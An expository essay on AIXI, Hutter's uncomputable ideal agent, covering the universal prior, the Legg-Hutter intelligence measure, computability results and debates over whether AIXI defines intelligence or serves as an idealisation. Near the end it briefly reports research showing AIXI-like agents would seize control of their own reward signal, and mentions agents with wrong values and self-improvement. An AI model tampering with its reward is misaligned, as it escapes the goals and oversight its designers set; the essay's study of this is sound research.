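# AIXI as a definition of intelligence, and whether "AIXI-type" is a useful class of algorithms

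## What AIXI is

AIXI is a mathematical description of an agent that learns to act well in an unknown environment, assuming only that some computer program could generate that environment. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 and developed it in his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). The name combines "AI" with the Greek letter ξ (xi), Hutter's symbol for the probabilities the agent uses. No computer can run AIXI, and in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter calls it more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm.

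*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) offers AIXI, an agent that nobody can build, as a candidate for an exact statement of the problem of artificial intelligence. Hutter argues that such a statement is needed because unlimited computing power would not solve the problem by itself. With enough computing power, chess becomes trivial, since a machine can search every line of play to the end, but driving a car would not become trivial, because nobody has stated exactly what the problem is.

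Hutter built AIXI from older ideas. Decision theory already had a method for planning under known probabilities. To handle unknown probabilities, Hutter used Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, published in two parts in March and June 1964. History of Information's *Solomonoff Begins Algorithmic Information Theory* dates that field to those two papers. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter published a numerical measure of intelligence on which AIXI gets the highest possible score. People disagree about whether this work defines intelligence, supplies a useful ideal, or has little to do with systems that people can build, and much of the disagreement depends on details of the construction.

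### Acting in an environment

The agent and its environment take turns. On each turn the agent outputs an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation (such as a camera image) and a reward (a number). Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give the example of a game in which someone tosses two coins and the player guesses how many will land heads. The guess is the action, the settled coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. With fair coins the player should always guess one head, which is right half the time. With biased coins another guess may do better, in which case a player who keeps track of the results will eventually switch to it.

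The reward defines the agent's task. Legg and Hutter wanted a way to set an agent any task without assuming that it understands language, so they used rewards, as animal trainers do. In a narrow sense the agent's goal is always to collect reward, but anything can be the source of that reward. In chess, for example, the agent could receive a long run of zeros during the game and then a 1 at the end if it wins.

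A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history of actions, observations and rewards. Hutter treats the whole history as the state, so no state ever occurs twice. Many learning algorithms instead assume that the environment moves among a manageable number of states, so that what the agent learns in a state applies when it returns. Hutter pictures the agent and the environment as two machines that write to each other on a pair of tapes, each with a working tape that the other cannot read.

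An agent that had the correct probabilities for what the environment will do could calculate its best action by a procedure called expectimax. The procedure starts at the last turn and finds, for every history that could lead there, the action with the highest expected reward. It then goes back one turn. For each action, it averages over the percepts that might follow, counting both the immediate reward and the value already calculated for the next turn, and keeps the best action. It repeats this step until it reaches the present. Legg and Hutter's example of a playground slide shows why the agent needs to look ahead. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward each turn and climbing gives none, but sliding down on the turn after climbing gives far more than two turns of rest. An agent that maximised only its next reward would stay at the bottom for ever.

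### Predicting with every program at once

The agent generally does not have the correct probabilities, so AIXI needs a substitute that works in any environment. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) proposed assigning probabilities to sequences of symbols according to the lengths of the programs that produce them.

To measure those lengths one must first settle on a universal Turing machine, that is, a computer that can run any program. This is the reference machine, *U*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x* is the length in bits of the shortest program *p* that makes *U* output *x*:

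$$K(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while the results of a trillion coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the string itself.

Now imagine feeding *U* with fair coin flips in place of a program. The chance that the flips spell out one particular program of ℓ bits is 2 to the power of minus ℓ, so each extra bit halves it. The universal prior gives a string *x* the total probability of all the programs whose output begins with *x*:

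$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here *x*\* stands for any string that starts with *x*. The formula combines the old maxim of keeping every hypothesis that fits the evidence, which Hutter credits to Epicurus, with Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. Legg and Hutter point out that intelligence tests reward this preference for simplicity. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although the polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the four numbers just as well and gives 58 next. Under the universal prior, both continuations get some weight, but 10 gets most of it.

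The prior also has a strong theorem behind it. Let μ be the true probability distribution of a sequence of bits, and assume only that some program can compute μ. In 1978 Solomonoff proved a bound which Hutter gives in this form:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}\big[(\xi_t - \mu_t)^2\big] \le \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu) + \text{constant}$$

In it ξ*ₜ* and μ*ₜ* are the predicted and the true probability that the next bit is 0. The left side adds up the squared errors over an infinite future, and the right side is finite, so the errors must shrink towards zero. If the shortest program for μ has 1,000 bits, the squared errors sum to no more than about 347 plus the constant. The sequence itself may be random. A very short program can compute the probabilities of real coin flips, even though no program prints their results. The theorem covers only prediction. Hutter concedes that no agent that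 acts can have a comparable bound on lost reward. The traps that Aslanides mentions in *AIXIjs* show why. In these environments, a single wrong move does damage that no later move can repair.

### The equation

AIXI is what results from putting the universal prior into expectimax. Write *eᵢ* for the percept of turn *i*, that is, the observation together with the reward *rᵢ*, and 1:*m* for "turns 1 to *m*". In Hutter's one-line version, put into this shorter notation, the action on turn *k* is

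$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \big[r_k + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a program that might be the environment, and its weight depends on its length ℓ(*q*). The last sum includes only programs that output exactly the percepts *e*₁ to *eₘ* when *U* runs them with the actions *a*₁ to *aₘ* as input. The actions and percepts before turn *k* have already happened, and the rest belong to one imagined future. The last sum is therefore the total weight of the programs that fit the past and would produce that future.

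The square bracket holds the total reward from now until turn *m*, the end of the agent's life. The operators to its left alternate between maximising over actions and summing over percepts, as in any expectimax calculation, because the agent sees the percept of turn *k* before it chooses the action of turn *k*+1. The "arg max" at the front returns the best action, whereas "max" would return only that action's value.

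AIXI learns without a separate learning term in its equation. As the history grows, programs whose output doesn't match it drop out of the last sum, and the remaining programs determine the next action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* describes the agent as starting "at birth" with every possible environment and narrowing the class as data come in.

Suppose, for example, that only two programs fit the history so far, one of 3 bits and one of 5. (In reality, infinitely many would fit.) Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, and dividing each by the total, 5/32, gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The agent can go left or right. Under the 3-bit program, going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives 0, while under the 5-bit program the rewards are reversed.

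| | 3-bit program (0.8) | 5-bit program (0.2) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

When only one turn remains, AIXI goes left. Hutter's equation omits the division by 5/32, but this doesn't affect the choice because the ratio of 1/8 to 1/32 is the same as that of 0.8 to 0.2. If another turn follows and going left brings a reward of 0, that percept rules out the 3-bit program, which would have output a 1. The 3-bit program's probability falls to 0 and the 5-bit program's rises to 1, so going right is now the better action.

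The same example shows why AIXI alternates between maximising and averaging. Suppose two turns remain, with the same rewards on both. The plan "go left, then go left again if that earned a reward and switch if it didn't" earns 2 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2, an average of 1.8. An agent that had to fix both actions in advance would average at most 1.6, by going left twice.

Many papers formulate AIXI with probability distributions over percepts instead of deterministic programs. They take a class of environments ν, give each a positive weight, and add them up into a single mixture environment, also called ξ. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) then defines AIXI as the optimal policy in ξ. That definition would fit any countable class of environments and any positive weights. Aslanides instead uses "AIξ" for the general recipe and reserves "AIXI" for the case where the class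 includes everything computable and the weights are 2^(−*K*(ν)).

### The score that AIXI maximises

Legg and Hutter began from a sentence that sums up many informal definitions: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They turned it into a formula for the intelligence of a policy π:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

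*E* is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and *V* is the expected total reward of π in environment μ. The weight applies Occam's razor again, so doing well in a simple environment counts for more than doing well in a complicated one. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low on this measure because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many.

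AIXI's top score on Υ follows from the definitions. Averaging a policy's reward within each environment, and then across environments by weight, gives the same number as averaging it once in the mixture ξ. So Υ(π) is the expected reward of π in the mixture, and AIXI is defined as the policy that maximizes it. For example, if the two programs above were the only environments, the policy "go left" would score 1/8 and the policy "go right" 1/32, the same numbers that led AIXI to go left. Legg and Hutter openly derived Υ from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had built to reflect the equations for AIXI, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise presents AIXI as the upper bound of the measure "by definition".

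The identity holds only if AIXI and the measure use the same reference machine, weights and way of counting reward. The weights can differ because the universal prior is commonly written in two ways, as a sum over programs or as a sum over probability distributions. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) notes that for sequence prediction the two agree up to a multiplicative constant, which does not guarantee the same best action in every case. If the reference machines differ, AIXI is not guaranteed to rank first.

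### What has to come from outside

Hutter describes the theory as parameter-free. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it "nearly parameter-free", which is more accurate because the equation determines an action only after someone has made four choices.

One choice in AIXI's definition is the reference machine. Switching from one universal machine to another adds at most a fixed number of bits to any string's complexity, equal to the length of a program that makes the new machine simulate the old one. Legg and Hutter expect that number to be small for reasonable machines. How much the choice can affect an agent's behaviour is a separate question.

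Someone must also choose how far ahead the agent looks. Hutter's one-line version uses a fixed lifetime *m*. The usual alternative is to discount later rewards. At a rate of 0.95 per turn, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 if it is ten turns away and roughly 0.004 if it is a hundred turns away, so the agent effectively plans some 20 turns ahead. Legg and Hutter object that any such limit is too short for some task (five moves of foresight are enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess), so their measure caps the total reward of each environment instead of discounting. In 2003 Hutter considered the horizon the only nontrivial one of these dependences.

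Defining AIXI also involves choosing the sets of possible actions and percepts. Hutter requires these sets to be finite and expects them to introduce no bias if they are simple, such as the set of all 65,536-bit strings.

AIXI's equation includes a reward, *r*, but doesn't specify where it comes from. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain and suggests basing its reward partly on the state of its battery and body and partly on a teacher's judgment. Without the teacher, he adds, the robot would at first just run out of power. A different designer could reward something else. *Value Under Ignorance* goes further and replaces the sum of rewards with a general utility function, which changes the agent's goal but keeps its method of prediction and planning.

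### Why no computer can run it

The obstacle is the last sum in the equation, which requires finding out which programs fit the history so that their weights can be added up. If a program has reproduced the first hundred percepts correctly and then stopped producing output, it may be working on the next one or stuck in a loop. There is no general way to find out which, and this is Alan Turing's halting problem. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes how running more programs for longer produces a series of ever larger estimates of the prior, but nobody can know how much weight is still missing. In the two-program case, if the 3-bit program needed a billion years to print its output, the 5-bit program would look like the only candidate until then, and the estimate would favour going right.

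Hutter wrote in 2012 that AIXI is "only limit-computable". A quantity is limit-computable if some program can keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, even though no one can tell when it has. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI in its usual form is not even limit-computable, for two reasons. First, when two actions have exactly equal value, either will do, but a procedure that compares running estimates may switch between them forever. Second, when the agent's future is infinite, the standard formula counts only futures in which the environment never stops producing percepts, and these are even harder to identify.

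Leike and Hutter solved both problems by redefining value for the infinite case and accepting an agent whose expected reward is within any chosen margin ε of the best possible. This agent is limit-computable. They consider limit computability a minimum requirement, because they think an ideal that ordinary machines cannot approach even in the limit would be useless as a guide to practical research.

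Although AIXI can be approached in the limit, it is not practical to run. Legg and Hutter observe that the planning would be infeasible even if Kolmogorov complexity were computable. With only two actions and two percepts, looking 20 turns ahead means considering about a trillion possible futures. Every computable version of AIXI therefore restricts the programs it considers, the depth of its search or the time it spends.

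## The case that AIXI defines intelligence

To argue from AIXI's top score on Υ that AIXI defines the upper end of intelligence, one must show on other grounds that Υ measures intelligence. Anyone can write down a score that a favourite agent maximises, and Υ began as a ranking that Hutter had built around AIXI. In 2007, Legg and Hutter argued for the formula from what psychologists mean by "intelligence".

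### From expert definitions to a formula

Legg and Hutter start with ten definitions of human intelligence. W. F. Dearborn defined it as "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience". David Wechsler, who designed a widely used family of IQ tests, described it as the ability to act purposefully, think rationally and deal effectively with the environment. For Robert Sternberg, it was skill at achieving whatever one wants from life. All ten definitions describe an individual dealing with something outside itself, and most include success without specifying the goal. They also emphasize learning and adapting, which would be pointless if the individual already knew everything about its surroundings. Legg and Hutter combine these features into the informal definition behind their formula, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

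Legg and Hutter chose these ten definitions because the definitions share an outlook, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. How Legg and Hutter treat less convenient definitions is a better test. A statement signed by 52 experts lists reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning. Legg and Hutter answer that intelligence is the effect of such abilities, and that another kind of agent might get the same effect from abilities that humans lack. They dismiss Lewis Terman's "ability to carry on abstract thinking" because it only moves the problem to defining abstract thinking. They reject a 1921 definition based on knowledge because a library holds a lot of knowledge but can't use it.

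Herbert Woodrow's definition of intelligence as the "capacity to acquire capacity" is a harder case, because it raises the question of whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns quickly but makes mistakes that an adult would avoid. Legg and Hutter reply that an agent might solve a hard problem at once only because it has experience, or after a very long time only because it tried everything. They conclude that an intelligent agent learns as fast as the problem allows.

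Legg and Hutter then express each part of the informal definition mathematically. An agent is any rule for choosing actions, whether a program or a person pressing buttons follows it. Rewards represent goals, and expected total reward measures success. Legg and Hutter admit that putting rewards in the environment is a simplification, since the universe doesn't hand out rewards and the pain of touching something hot arises inside the person. But an agent with full control over its own reward could set it to the maximum. A more accurate model would have a separate goal system that observes the state of the environment and issues rewards. They include this system in the environment for convenience.

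Legg and Hutter define the "wide range" of environments as every environment whose probabilities a program can compute. Without that limit, most environments would have little structure to learn, and no computer could test an agent in them. The physical universe may not be computable in this sense, though they know of no evidence for that. If it isn't, they expect that a computable approximation would still be accurate enough for a high-scoring agent to cope.

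Combining an agent's scores across environments into one number requires weights. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally, but that doesn't determine which should count for more. The argument for giving simple environments more weight is that intelligent reasoners prefer simple hypotheses, and a measure of intelligence should on average reward them for it.

The words "on average" matter because an intelligent agent can still do badly in a particular environment. Suppose a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who answers yes gets the note, and a player who answers no loses it. By the thirteenth note any sensible player is answering yes every time, but on that round the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A dim player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter maintain that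 yes was still the intelligent answer. Their definition gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, and a game that pays for every yes normally has a shorter program than the same game with an exception in round thirteen. The sensible player therefore does better on average, despite losing in the game with the exception.

Legg and Hutter weight environments by their complexity, giving simpler ones more weight, because Occam's razor applies to hypotheses about the world whether or not the details of the world affect the reward. One might instead give more weight to difficult environments, since people often describe intelligence as the ability to handle complexity. But a complex environment isn't necessarily difficult, since it could give full reward whatever the agent did. Legg (2008) concedes in *Machine Super Intelligence* that weighting by the complexity of the simplest good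 solution may have some merit, so the informal definition doesn't require weighting by the complexity of the environment.

The unequal weights do answer one objection. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, no method beats any other on average if all possible problems count equally. Υ weights problems unequally, so the theorems don't apply to it.

### How simple agents rank

If the formula captures intelligence, it should rank simple agents sensibly. Legg and Hutter argue that it does for the following agents, listed roughly from worst to best.

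| Agent | How it acts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random agent | Picks every action at random | All regularities |
| Deep Blue | Plays chess | Everything except chess |
| Basic learner | 90% of the time, takes the action that has paid best after the current observation; otherwise acts at random | Patterns that span several turns |
| Learner with memory | Does the same, but keeps its statistics for the last two turns | Rewards that require a sacrifice now |
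| Learner with foresight | Also adds up its estimates of the next two rewards | Longer plans |
| AIXI | Maximises expected reward under the universal prior | Nothing that would raise its average |

The learners behave differently in two small environments. In the first, the agent earns a reward only when its action differs from its previous one. The learner with memory can learn to alternate, but the basic learner can't because it keeps no record of its last action. The second is the playground slide, where the learner with foresight chooses to climb, while the two simpler learners climb only when a random move takes them up the ladder.

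The order is plausible, but most of it rests on intuition. Legg and Hutter rank the basic learner above the random agent because it should do better in almost all environments. Their alternating game seems to be an exception. The random agent changes its action half the time and so collects half the available reward on average, while the basic learner tends to repeat actions that have earned reward and so changes less often. One exception doesn't overturn the ranking, but this environment is very simple, and simple environments get the most weight. Nobody has added up the scores from the rest. Legg and Hutter say that for more complex agents it is usually hard to establish which scores higher.

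Deep Blue's low rank is meant to count in favour of the measure. If the rules of chess had changed, Garry Kasparov would still have been a formidable player, while Deep Blue would have been useless until people reworked it. By the same reasoning, Legg reaches the less comfortable result that an agent that can only learn to predict the sequences 0000… and 1111… outranks Deep Blue, because the environments it succeeds in have much shorter programs. If, for example, one of these prediction games takes 20 bits to specify and chess takes 1,000, the prediction game counts for 2⁹⁸⁰ (about 10²⁹⁵) times as much as chess.

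Legg calls this counter-intuitive and attributes it to the measure's strong emphasis on simple problems. He adds that such cases arise only with artificial specialists, since any human who can play chess can also continue a row of zeros. This defence is fair for people but weaker for machines, where artificial specialists are common and where the definition was supposed to help. Legg himself concludes that by 2008 the field had gone backwards on this scale, because it had moved from weak general systems to strong narrow ones.

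It is unclear where humans rank. They would do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses. Legg and Hutter leave open whether a person would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms.

### What the definition is for

An IQ score compares a person with a population. This works badly for machines, because some may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and their average changes with technology. Υ gives each agent a number that doesn't depend on how other agents perform, and its definition doesn't refer to human senses, language or culture. It does depend on a reference machine, and Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the choice of machine can change how agents rank. Hutter prefers a measure to a yes-or-no definition because agents can be more or less intelligent and any threshold would be arbitrary.

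AIXI also marks the upper end of the scale. Its score is the maximum over all policies, including those no computer could follow, so Legg can claim that it bounds the intelligence of every future machine, regardless of hardware or algorithm. Hutter (2009) argues in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* that a formal definition would let researchers compare approaches and judge the field's progress. He expects gains like those that followed when scientists precisely defined concepts such as energy and temperature.

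No one can compute Υ, but Legg and Hutter argue that it can still serve as a definition, and they compare it to the definition of randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity of any kind. No one can check a sequence for every regularity, so in practice people run a set of statistical tests. If they defined randomness as passing those tests, somebody could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter therefore think it is better to define the concept cleanly and keep improving the tests. This is a good answer to the complaint that a definition must be practical, but it doesn't show that Υ is the right definition, because a flawed formula could be just as uncomputable.

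The measure also favors agents that learn from less data. If two agents both eventually discover the best action, the one that needs fewer trials will normally have collected more reward along the way. The measure ignores how much computation an agent uses, which Legg and Hutter regard as a separate matter of efficiency. *From AGI to ASI* describes Solomonoff's method as the corresponding ideal for prediction because, averaged over all computable environments, it has the lowest cumulative error and makes the fewest mistakes. The paper accordingly treats AIXI as marking the greatest data efficiency any intelligent system could have.

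### Performance and understanding

Several of the definitions Legg and Hutter collected mention more than success. The American Psychological Association's, for instance, includes the ability to understand complex ideas. Υ depends only on what an agent does, and there are two well-known philosophical arguments against definitions of that sort.

A computer passes the Turing test if a judge can't tell it from a person in typed conversation. Ned Block imagined a machine that passes by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding a word. Both conclude that however well a system behaves, it may lack intelligence or understanding.

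Legg and Hutter call their approach "unabashedly functional", so they don't care how the table works if it really does work across a huge range of environments. They argue that if understanding makes a measurable difference to performance in some well-defined situation, Υ already counts it, and if it doesn't, it has no practical importance. They say the same of consciousness and emotion, without denying that these exist, but they expect creativity, suitably defined, to matter a good deal for performance.

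Block's example is more than a remote possibility on this measure. A complete look-up table is just a policy written out, so the mathematics can't distinguish the table from a machine that reasons. Nor would the table have to be infinite. Total reward in each environment is bounded, so after enough turns the remaining rewards add almost nothing to the average. A finite table of AIXI's actions up to that point would score as close to the maximum as anyone wished. (Nobody could compile it, of course.)

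So the defence depends entirely on this reply, and how convincing the reply is depends on what one wants from a definition. Legg and Hutter say that their goal is to build powerful and flexible machines. For that purpose, it seems right to ignore any property that never affects what a machine can do. But someone who thinks that intelligence depends partly on how an answer is produced can accept everything they say about the table's performance and still deny that the table is intelligent. The dilemma shows that such a person is interested in something with no practical effect on performance, but not that the word "intelligence" never refers to it.

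### A scale with AIXI at the end

*From AGI to ASI*, which Tim Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in June 2026 and later revised, uses the measure for a different purpose, to describe how AI might develop after it reaches human level. Legg and Hutter both contributed to it. It places systems on a continuum of Legg-Hutter intelligence. It defines "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) as one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually every task of human interest. Increasingly powerful systems can approach AIXI, the upper end of the continuum, but never reach it.

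*From AGI to ASI* illustrates the second level with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably beat them, perhaps in a tenth of the time. The technology is limited to 2010 because better tools make people more capable. Without a limit, the experts could first build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem.

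It is unclear how much Υ contributes here. Genewein and colleagues say that they don't use the score literally, and that they need no exact thresholds as long as the two levels are far apart on it. Yet they define both levels by human performance on tasks that matter to humans, while Υ covers all computable tasks and gives the most weight to the simplest. Nobody has measured a human or a current AI system on Υ, and in 2007 Legg and Hutter weren't sure that humans would score especially well. The large gap between the two levels on Υ is therefore an assumption rather than a measurement, though a reasonable one given how broad the abilities in question are.

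*From AGI to ASI* argues that, because AIXI is a learning algorithm, it should be compared with a language model's design and training procedure together, based on performance over a whole lifetime. A trained model should be compared with an AIXI that has already received the same training data. Even then, a specialised system might outperform AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks. AIXI's advantage is guaranteed only eventually, as the set of tasks grows towards the full range that Υ covers.

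This is because AIXI is optimal in the sense that it has the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Other agents can beat it in individual environments. In the example with two programs, an agent that always goes right does better than AIXI if the 5-bit program is the real environment.

One objection is that this is the wrong average, because most computable environments interest no one. *From AGI to ASI* suggests restricting the measure to tasks of "current and future human interest". This could mean dropping all other tasks, which would also lose many of AIXI's guarantees, or keeping every task and changing the weights. Either way, someone has to decide what interests humans, so a scale meant to be defined without reference to humans would depend on them. In 2009 Hutter had already listed as an open question whether the measure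 was too general.

Genewein and colleagues concede other shortcomings. AIXI is uncomputable, and simple algorithms that approximate it need rapidly growing computation for steady gains. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, from which an engineer can't immediately work out how to build a modern engine, and grant that AIXI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. AIXI also lies outside the class of environments it considers, so it cannot represent itself as part of the world. They also concede that average performance over all computable worlds may not be the relevant measure for systems meant to be useful in ours.

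### How good is the best agent?

In 2009 Hutter wrote that "a convincing notion of optimality is still lacking" for AIXI. The main difficulty, he explained, is finding a meaning of "optimal" that is strong enough to be interesting but that some agent can still satisfy. He had shown that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. He had also shown that a variant of AIXI eventually performs as well as an agent that knew the environment from the start, provided the class of environments makes this possible. He considered these results important but not strong enough to remove all doubt. He thought Solomonoff's theory of prediction was in much better shape.

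Hutter also mentions an "easy way out", which is to regard AIXI as optimal by construction because it maximises expected reward under its own prior. The exact sense of optimality in *From AGI to ASI* is essentially the same. This sense is mathematically sound, but it gives no independent reason to call AIXI intelligent. That reason has to come from the argument about expert definitions, or from proofs that AIXI would behave in ways that people recognise as intelligent.

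Few such proofs existed when Hutter reviewed the traits of intelligence in 2012. AIXI's equation includes planning but not logical reasoning, which he expected to emerge if it helps the agent collect reward. He expected creativity to emerge for the same reason, since creative people tend to be more successful, but nobody had formalised or proved this. The same was true of most of the traits. Even for prediction, where AIXI uses Solomonoff's own method, Hutter had only weak and limited results showing that AIXI predicts well when rewarded for it, which he found curious.

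## The case that AIXI is a useful idealisation, whether or not it is a definition

One can reject Υ as a definition of intelligence and still think AIXI is worth studying as an idealisation, even though it describes no real agent. Physics students learn about frictionless planes and massless ropes, although neither exists, because these models are simple enough to solve and physicists know roughly how wrong they are.

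### Two comparisons with physics

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), an early researcher on the risks of advanced AI, called AIXI "the perfect rolling sphere of advanced agent theory". Yudkowsky and Muhia make the same comparison in *AIXI*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong. The claim is that people need to understand the ideal case first, because someone who can't picture a perfect sphere rolling down a slope has little hope of understanding a dented ball on gravel.

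In physics, treating a ball as a perfect sphere also gives approximately right answers. A solid sphere rolling down a slope without slipping accelerates at five-sevenths of the rate of a block sliding down it without friction, whatever the sphere's size or weight. A physicist can then add air resistance and calculate how much the answer changes. Nobody can yet calculate how far a given real agent will depart from AIXI.

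*From AGI to ASI* compares AIXI theory with thermodynamics, which sets a limit on every heat engine. An engine that takes in heat at 800 kelvin and releases it at 300 can turn at most 62.5% of that heat into work, whatever its design. Genewein and colleagues want AIXI to provide a limit of this kind. They say one can study superintelligence from below, by extrapolating from current systems, or from above, by asking what no system could exceed. Extrapolation could mislead if superintelligence turns out to be very different from today's AI, but a limit would still apply.

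This comparison requires less of AIXI than Yudkowsky's does, because a limit doesn't have to resemble the things it limits. It also allows for engineering to come before theory. Engineers had been building steam engines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot worked out their limit in 1824, and Genewein and colleagues accept that someone may build a superintelligence before the theory is complete. However, an engineer can calculate Carnot's limit and see how close an engine comes to it, while a developer can't use AIXI's score to find out how much a system could improve, because that score is uncomputable.

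### Proving things about agents nobody has built

Physicists have often worked out what is possible long before anyone could do it. Richard Feynman pointed out in 1959 that known physics would allow someone to write the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin, and by 2007 Israeli scientists had printed a Bible on a smaller area. Eric Drexler called such work "exploratory engineering". *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) proposes doing the same for AI, using the mathematical form of whole classes of future agents to predict how they would behave. Testing and formal verification can show whether an existing system is safe, but can't be applied to one that doesn't exist yet.

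They acknowledge that approximating AIXI may be a poor way to build human-level AI. They value AIXI because it was the first model of intelligent behaviour across many domains that was specified completely enough for formal arguments. Without such a specification, people who disagree about whether a very intelligent machine would interfere with its own reward can only appeal to intuition. The specification allowed Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau to show in 2011 that several classes of AIXI-like agents would seize control of their reward signal and that some other agents would not.

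Muehlhauser and Hibbard's precedent comes from computer security. In 1973 Butler Lampson used theoretical models to identify the "confinement problem" of how to stop a program from leaking the data it handles, and other researchers then worked on it. A proof about AIXI-like agents could be useful in the same way, by drawing attention to a problem early.

Muehlhauser and Hibbard exclude the original AIXI from exploratory engineering because it is uncomputable. Feynman's tiny encyclopaedia was physically possible, though the tools of 1959 couldn't make it, whereas no computer of any size could run AIXI. They rely on variants that assume the environment contains a finite amount of information, which a large enough computer could run. But a theorem about AIXI doesn't automatically hold for a computable variant, and a theorem about one variant may not hold for another, so each extension needs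 its own proof. Applying a theorem to a real machine also requires showing that the machine belongs to the class the theorem covers.

### What more computing power would not fix

Aslanides describes AIXI and its variants as attempts to say what would count as rational behaviour "if computation weren't an issue". The history of computer chess shows why that question is worth asking. *Unbounded analysis*, an essay on doing research by first setting aside limits on computation, starts with the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine that was causing a sensation in 1836. Edgar Allan Poe argued, correctly, that a person must be hidden inside, but he also argued that no machine could ever play chess. He reasoned that each step in a calculating machine like Charles Babbage's follows necessarily from the last, whereas a chess player never knows which move the opponent will choose.

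In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play chess perfectly by searching every legal line of play to the end. The search is finite because a game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. No computer could complete it, and Deep Blue's win over Kasparov took another 47 years and several new ideas. Still, Shannon knew what work a chess machine had to do. Poe lacked that knowledge, and faster machinery would not have supplied it.

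*Unbounded analysis* concludes that if you can't solve a problem with unlimited computing power, you can't solve it with a limited amount. This must be true, since any program that works on a small computer would also work on an unlimited one. But that doesn't mean people have to find the unlimited solution first. Researchers trained neural networks to recognise faces without writing down an exact rule for what counts as a face.

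AIXI has all the computing power it could use, so any difficulty it still faces must have another cause. Planning isn't difficult for it, because it considers every possible future, but it can still be uncertain about its environment. In the example with two programs, no amount of calculation could reveal which one was the real environment. *From AGI to ASI* explains that AIXI explores whenever it expects the information to earn enough reward later. It needs no extra bonus for novelty, and it stops exploring once it is sufficiently sure of its environment.

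Unlimited computation also doesn't supply the right goal. According to *Unbounded analysis*, Hutter's proposal made it possible for the first time to point in a completely precise way to an agent with the wrong values. AIXI plans perfectly well for whatever reward it receives, so if it does something its designers didn't want, the cause isn't a lack of intelligence. *Unbounded analysis* also says that nobody knows how to specify a good agent that can alter or damage its own hardware, even for an unlimited computer.

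### Learning from exact failures

Cole Wyeth, who worked on *From AGI to ASI* with Hutter and Legg, thinks that AIXI's failures are a reason to study it. He set out to rebut nearly every criticism of AIXI, but later decided that many were roughly right and just not formal enough. He argues that even critics usually accept that AIXI is an excellent model for a restricted setting. If it fails outside that setting, a proof of the failure should show which assumption a better theory has to drop. He points out that complexity theorists, who study how much computation problems require, routinely prove theorems about the obstacles they face.

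AIXI's trouble with other agents like itself is a good example. AIXI's hypotheses are all computable and AIXI is not, so none of them can contain a second AIXI. If two AIXIs played rock-paper-scissors, neither could represent its opponent. The assumption to drop is clearly that every hypothesis is computable. *From AGI to ASI* cites a 2025 extension by Meulemans and colleagues that drops it, using a class of environments that can include other universal agents.

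Wyeth would like a similarly precise account of self-improving AI. He concedes that the original AIXI doesn't help explain self-improvement, since it is already optimal by its own standard and would gain nothing by rewriting its code. He hopes to prove that direct approximations of AIXI can't improve themselves, and then to find the smallest change that would let them. He wants to delay self-improving AI, and identifying that change would help show what to avoid.

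Wyeth also argues that AIXI could give researchers a common language. His field, agent foundations, tries to describe mathematically what agents are and how they should reason. He worries that it has split into separate approaches with their own tools, but most people in it know at least a little about AIXI. This is a reasonable argument about coordination, but it doesn't show that AIXI's assumptions are the right ones to share. The field's shared knowledge of AIXI is also slight so far. By Wyeth's own account, academic papers on AIXI are sparse, and some of the last major progress came in Jan Leike's doctoral work in the 2010s.

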